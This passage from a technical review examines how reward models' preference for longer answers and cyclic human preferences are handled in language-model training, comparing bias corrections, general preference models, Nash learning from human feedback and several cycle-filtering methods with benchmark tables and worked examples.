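- **Calculate the correction from at least two sets of answers,** for example one that people judged and one that language models judged, and see whether the outcome changes.
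- **Use an independent judge.** A judge that follows the same criteria as the reward may share its mistakes.

These checks would considerably increase the computation a trial needs, since each combination of strength and starting model needs its own training run or selection test. Best-of-N selection needs less because it involves no training.

### Replies open to the methods' authors

A defender of the criticised methods could reply that the proof shows what can happen, but not how often it does. *Reward Bias Substitution* itself cites a study by Wen and colleagues (2025) that trained policies with ten reward models. The reward models' accuracy on a fixed test set had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N selection and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. Such accuracy scores are useful evidence, but they can't settle whether a particular correction worked.

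The proof also requires test answers that differ from what the starting model writes. If the test answers come from the starting model and β is known, an analyst can weight each answer by e^(corrected reward/β) and estimate the result of training without training the model. According to the paper, this is possible, but the estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely produces.

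The standard for success is also demanding, because it requires that no other unwanted feature change by more than the measurement noise. Most developers would accept better answers with a slightly different tone, and the 12 works that reported better quality may well have achieved that.

The penalty experiment is limited evidence against the published methods, because it used none of them. It tested one small model with one reward model, and the researchers fixed the strength of the penalty instead of estimating it from the reward model's bias. A weight below 4 might have shortened answers without harming accuracy. Shinoda and colleagues found that a plain penalty improved the length-controlled win rate, but they did not measure confidence.

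Methods that change the data can also be defended on the grounds that the proof covers only corrections that subtract something from a score. The paper says its conclusion should also hold for changes to the data or the loss, but gives no separate proof.

Developers could also correct several biases at once. In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) train a reward model to ignore a group of features, including wordiness and an agreeable tone. They report better accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and less reliance on these features in the trained models.

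In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025) use a language model to infer which quality, such as clarity or conciseness, decided each human choice. During later rounds of training, their method writes these qualities into the model's instructions in the same proportions as in the human data. The length-controlled win rate rose by 7.66 points over the starting model, about 2 points more than with repeated DPO. Length bias also fell, although the method doesn't single out length.

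*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that tracking several features can show that none of them replaced length, but an unmeasured feature could still have done so.

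## Methods that represent or remove cycles

Developers who correct for length must still decide how to handle cycles. Some researchers regard cycles as real preferences that a single score per answer cannot represent, and build models that can represent them. Others regard most cycles as mistakes and filter them out before training. Both groups report better results on benchmarks, but neither approach settles whether a preference for longer answers should count.

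### Giving each answer a direction

The simplest way to allow cycles is to show a model both answers and have it predict which one people prefer. PairRM, a model from 2023, works this way, and so do language models used as judges. Such a model doesn't score each answer separately, so its predictions for different pairs can form a cycle. It is slower than a reward model, because comparing eight answers takes 28 runs, one for each pair, while a reward model needs eight. Its prediction may also change with the order of the answers.

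The general preference model, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids both problems. As Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, explain, it reads each answer separately but describes it by a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. In the smallest version the vector has two numbers, and the log-odds of preferring x to y are

ℓ(x,y) = x₁ × y₂ − x₂ × y₁

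Swapping the answers flips the sign, as it should. If we draw the vectors as arrows from a common centre, the formula equals the product of their lengths times the sine of the angle from x to y. An answer therefore beats every answer that lies less than 180° ahead of it, counting anticlockwise. Rock, scissors and paper fit easily:

| Answer | Angle | Vector |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0° | (1, 0) |
| Scissors | 120° | (−0.5, 0.87) |
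| Paper | 240° | (−0.5, −0.87) |

For rock against scissors, the formula gives log-odds of 1 × 0.87 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.87, which is a 70% chance that rock wins. Scissors against paper and paper against rock give the same result. Making each arrow about 7% longer raises the log-odds to 1 and the chance of winning to 73%, which matches the percentages in the cycle caused by a length threshold.

Vectors of two numbers cannot represent the three-answer cycle together with a fourth answer that beats all three. The three would have to lie within the 180° ahead of the fourth, but they are spread around the whole circle. Huang and colleagues prove that four numbers are enough, because the second pair can encode the fourth answer's advantage. They also claim that, however many numbers the vectors have, some cycle cannot be represented together with an overall winner. Their proof shows this only when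 the cycle's vectors are fixed in advance. With four or more numbers, their own earlier construction can represent the same cycle together with a winner.

### A score and a cycle in one model

Huang and colleagues' own model adds an ordinary score to the vectors:

log-odds = (score of x − score of y) + cyclic term

The cyclic term is the formula above with every arrow's length fixed at 1 and a strength that the model sets for each prompt. This resembles the Hodge decomposition, but the model learns both parts from the text and can apply them to new answers.

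The split fully separates overall preference from cycles only if the arrows average to zero. In one trained model the average was (0.13, −0.51), which is more than half as long as a single arrow. The "cyclic" term therefore also favoured some answers overall, so its size doesn't measure how circular the preferences were.

The first test used artificial cycles. The researchers judged each pair of three answers to a prompt on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, so that the choices formed a cycle. A fourth answer beat all three. The models first learned to recognise the winner, which raised accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle. The combined model learned to recognise the winner faster than a general preference model with four numbers and ended up more accurate. The general preference model with two numbers failed to learn the cycle, as expected from the geometry.

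On RewardBench 2, where a model must usually pick the one good answer out of four, the gains were small. The table gives the better of two sizes where the researchers tried two:

| Preference model | Accuracy, built on Gemma 2B | Accuracy, built on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single score | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Score plus cycle | 57.6% | 71.0% |

It isn't clear that cycles explain even these gains. When one answer is correct and three are wrong, a single score can in principle rank the correct answer first on every question, so the extra numbers may have helped in some other way. Huang and colleagues cite the "Ties" questions, which have several correct answers, as evidence that the model handles complex preferences. But the percentages imply that, with each of the two base models, it had only one more success in 102 than the best rival. Removing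 parts of the larger Llama version changed its average accuracy by up to 0.6 points, and raised it in two cases, so differences of this size may mean little.

### Nash learning from human feedback

If preferences are circular, a chatbot has no single reward to maximise. Munos and colleagues therefore proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the reward with a contest between policies. In Raheja and Pochhi's summary, the goal is a policy whose answers no other policy can beat more than half the time on average, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If one answer beats every other, the policy always gives that answer. In rock-paper-scissors, it plays each option a third of the time, because an opponent could exploit any other mix.

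Self-play is a common way to search for such a policy. The policy generates several answers to a prompt, and the preference model estimates how often each would beat another answer sampled from the policy. Training then multiplies each answer's probability by e^(η × win rate), where η sets the step size, and rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1.

Suppose the policy plays rock half the time and scissors and paper a quarter each, and the favored option in each pairing wins 73% of the time. Against this mix, paper wins 56% of the time, rock 50% and scissors 44%, so paper becomes more common. Once paper is common enough, scissors starts to gain. The policy can keep circling like this, but its average over many rounds approaches equal thirds. Huang and colleagues prove for their version that the average policy's distance from equilibrium, measured by how much a rival could gain, shrinks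 with the square root of the number of rounds. They ran only three rounds in their experiments and tested the latest model, not the average.

Their version also changes the preference model from round to round. It doubles the score part and leaves out the cyclic part in the first round. In the second, the weights are 1.71 and 0.29, and in the third, 1.58 and 0.42. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters this way and compared it with self-play using fixed preference models. The first three columns of results come from AlpacaEval. The last gives win rates on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, without any correction for length:

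| Preference model | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average answer length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before self-play) | 33.1% | 35.3% | 2,106 | 29.9% |
| Gemma, single score | 40.1% | 41.8% | 2,049 | 40.9% |
| Gemma, general preference model | 40.3% | 43.2% | 2,168 | 42.1% |
| Gemma, score plus cycle, fixed | 43.0% | 47.0% | 2,191 | 43.6% |
| Gemma, score plus cycle, changing | 44.8% | 46.9% | 2,111 | 46.8% |
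| Llama, single score | 40.6% | 44.0% | 2,165 | 43.7% |
| Llama, general preference model | 41.1% | 45.4% | 2,210 | 41.2% |
| Llama, score plus cycle, fixed | 40.6% | 46.3% | 2,245 | 44.6% |
| Llama, score plus cycle, changing | 41.9% | 44.8% | 2,171 | 44.7% |

With the Llama preference models, adding a fixed cyclic part raised the uncorrected win rate by 2.3 points over a single score, but the length-controlled win rate stayed at 40.6%. The answers were about 4% longer. With the Gemma preference models, a gain of about 3 points remained after controlling for length. Huang and colleagues note that policies trained with the general preference model tend to write longer answers.

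The changing weights gave the best length-controlled results in both cases, but they never gave the cyclic part even half its normal weight. With the Llama preference model, reversing the schedule so that the cyclic part came first lowered the length-controlled rate from 41.9% to 38.7%. This suggests that learning the overall ranking first helps. It is weak evidence that the cycles contain anything worth learning, and a run without the cyclic part would be a better test.

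### Removing cycles from a judge's training data

Filtering methods start from the opposite assumption. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, wanted to train a small model judge on the verdicts of a large one, Qwen2.5-Max, without passing on its inconsistencies. The large judge compared the answers of 14 chatbots in pairs, in both orders. The filter then works in four steps:

1. Draw an arrow between two answers if the judge preferred the same one in both orders. Otherwise, record a tie.
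2. Find each group of answers in which one can follow arrows and ties from any answer to any other and back. Every cycle lies inside such a group.
3. Within each group, rank the answers by how many others they beat or tied with. Answers with equal counts tie.
4. Discard every verdict that disagrees with the new ranking.

This removed about a fifth of the verdicts. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the full and the filtered data and tested both versions on answers from seven other chatbots. The share of answers caught in an inconsistent group fell from 64.3% to 50.5%. Removing a random fifth had little effect. (These percentages are far higher than the rates of true cycles among three answers, because a few ties can pull all seven answers into one group.)

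Agreement with people hardly changed, rising from 66.5% to 67.1%. This fits Brocai and Becker's argument that consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. The filter also removes much of the judge's position bias, which may account for some of its effect. When a verdict changed with the order of the answers, at most one of the two versions can agree with the new ranking, so the filter discards at least one.

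Yu and colleagues don't regard every cycle as a mistake. They note that a judge weighing several qualities can run into Condorcet's paradox.

### Removing cycles during training

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, make the stronger assumption that cycles come mainly from random error. In their theory, the answers have a true order, and each verdict independently matches it with the same probability, above one half. They contrast such errors with systematic ones, giving the example of a judge that always prefers longer answers.

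Topological consensus rewards is a method used during reinforcement learning. A policy writes several answers to a prompt, and a judge compares every pair. A quick procedure then ranks the answers by moving unbeaten answers to the front and answers that beat no others to the back. When neither kind remains, it takes the answer with the largest surplus of wins over losses. The method drops every verdict that contradicts this ranking, and each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses.

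The reasoning is sound if the errors are random. If the judge wrongly prefers the worst of eight answers to the best, that mistake can form a cycle with each of the six answers in between, which makes it easier to detect. In simulations with 8 to 12 answers and random errors, 85% of the dropped verdicts were wrong, compared with 20% of all verdicts. The paper warns that the method is worse at telling wrong verdicts from right ones when there are only three answers, and that it may discard valid preferences when cycles are genuine.

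Training Qwen3-14B with these rewards gave the following results on Arena-Hard, as averages over five runs:

| Reward | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 49.1% |
| Win rate, cycles left in | 51.6% |
| Random resolution of cycles | 51.6% |
| Scores from the Hodge decomposition | 52.5% |
| Topological consensus | 52.9% |

The runs varied by about one point, so the lead over plain win rates is modest and the lead over the Hodge scores could easily be chance. Results improved more clearly on a test of multi-turn conversation. The main results don't include answer lengths, so some of the gain could come from longer answers, although the judge had instructions not to be misled by length.

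A low cycle rate is weak evidence that a judge is accurate. The most accurate of four judging prompts was right 85.7% of the time and produced cycles in 6.7% of sets of four answers. The least accurate was right 76.8% of the time but produced cycles in only 2.3% of sets, because it declared more ties.

### Curation by agreement

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers curated comparisons for the Skywork reward models. Annotators first verified a small set, using search engines to check facts and running code to see whether it worked. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using these verified examples as a guide. After eight rounds, the developers had about a million pairs.

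They then turned to tens of millions of public comparisons. One check kept a pair only if its label agreed with a reward model trained on the human-verified data, and also with either the model judges or the best current reward model. This check removes cycles without detecting them, because labels that all agree with one set of scores cannot form a cycle.

Curation improved the reward models. On the RM-Bench pairs where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, the new 8-billion-parameter model was right 86.5% of the time, compared with 42.1% for an older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model. Much of the benefit came from human checking, which raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points in a test of a single round. Filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1.

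The developers also trained on the discarded pairs with their labels reversed, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average from 85.8% to 88.6%. Reversing the labels should not have helped if they were random noise, so many were probably wrong in a consistent way, which a search for cycles could have missed.

### The length-threshold cycle under each approach

In the earlier example, A is the best and shortest answer, C is the worst and longest, and people notice length only when the gap exceeds 100 words. They prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73% of the time.

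The Nash policy produces each answer a third of the time, with an average quality of 1 and an average length of 180 words. If people ignored length, A would beat both other answers, and the policy would always produce A, which has a quality of 2 and a length of 100 words. The effect of length therefore remains in the Nash solution and lowers average quality by one point. The solution's advantage over a Bradley–Terry fit is that it doesn't depend on how often people saw each pair, provided the preference model has learned each pair correctly.

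A stronger preference for length can make the Nash policy favor the middle answer, B. If the bonus for a large gap is 4 points instead of 3, C beats A 88% of the time, and the policy produces B 45% of the time and A and C 27% each. B gains because it beats C, which now beats A more often. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison would rank C first.

Topological consensus has nothing to go on here, because each answer has one win and one loss. It must start its order with an arbitrary answer, and that choice determines which verdict it drops:

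| Dropped verdict | Resulting order |
|---|---|
| C over A | A, B, C |
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |

Only the first order ranks the answers correctly by quality, and the second puts the best answer last. More data would not help. With one vote on each pair, the votes form a cycle about 41% of the time. Otherwise they give a clear order, but each answer is equally likely to come first. If the method breaks ties at random, all three answers receive the same reward on average.

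ELSPR's filter gives the three answers equal counts, treats all three pairs as ties and discards their verdicts, so a judge trained on the remaining data learns nothing about this case. Skywork-style curation would drop whichever verdict conflicted with its reward model's scores. That could well be C over A, but only because annotators had checked the quality of other answers.

A preference that adds a fixed 2 points per hundred words reverses the ranking without creating a cycle, so none of these methods detects it. Filtering removes nothing, and the Nash policy always outputs C, the worst answer.

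### What would show whether length should count

Repeating the same comparisons would show whether a cycle is noise. Random errors average out as judgments are added, whereas a cycle caused by a length threshold would persist as three stable majorities of 73%. If the choices are anonymous, repetition would still not show whether the cycle exists within individuals or only in the group. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof by Qin and colleagues that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of at least three answers, so two-way comparisons are not enough.

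A measure of length can then show how much of the cycle length explains. The model by Okahara and colleagues separates the part of a cycle that a measured feature of each pair explains from the rest. They tested it on simulations and records of dominance among animals, but a length gap above 100 words could serve as the feature. If the threshold is the only cause of the cycle, the bonus must equal the cycle sum of 3 points. Subtracting it from C's margin over A leaves A ahead of C by 2, and scores of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C fit all three pairs exactly.

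Here the cycle is useful evidence that a filter would have discarded. But the calculation requires knowing the threshold, and it would miss any additional bonus that grew by a fixed amount per word. It also gives only the size of the bonus, not whether C's extra words justified it.

Researchers could test this by cutting C to 100 words without losing information and checking whether readers still solve their problem equally well. If they do, the bonus was for length alone, and a developer would have good reason to remove it. If readers do worse, some of the bonus was deserved because the extra words helped them.
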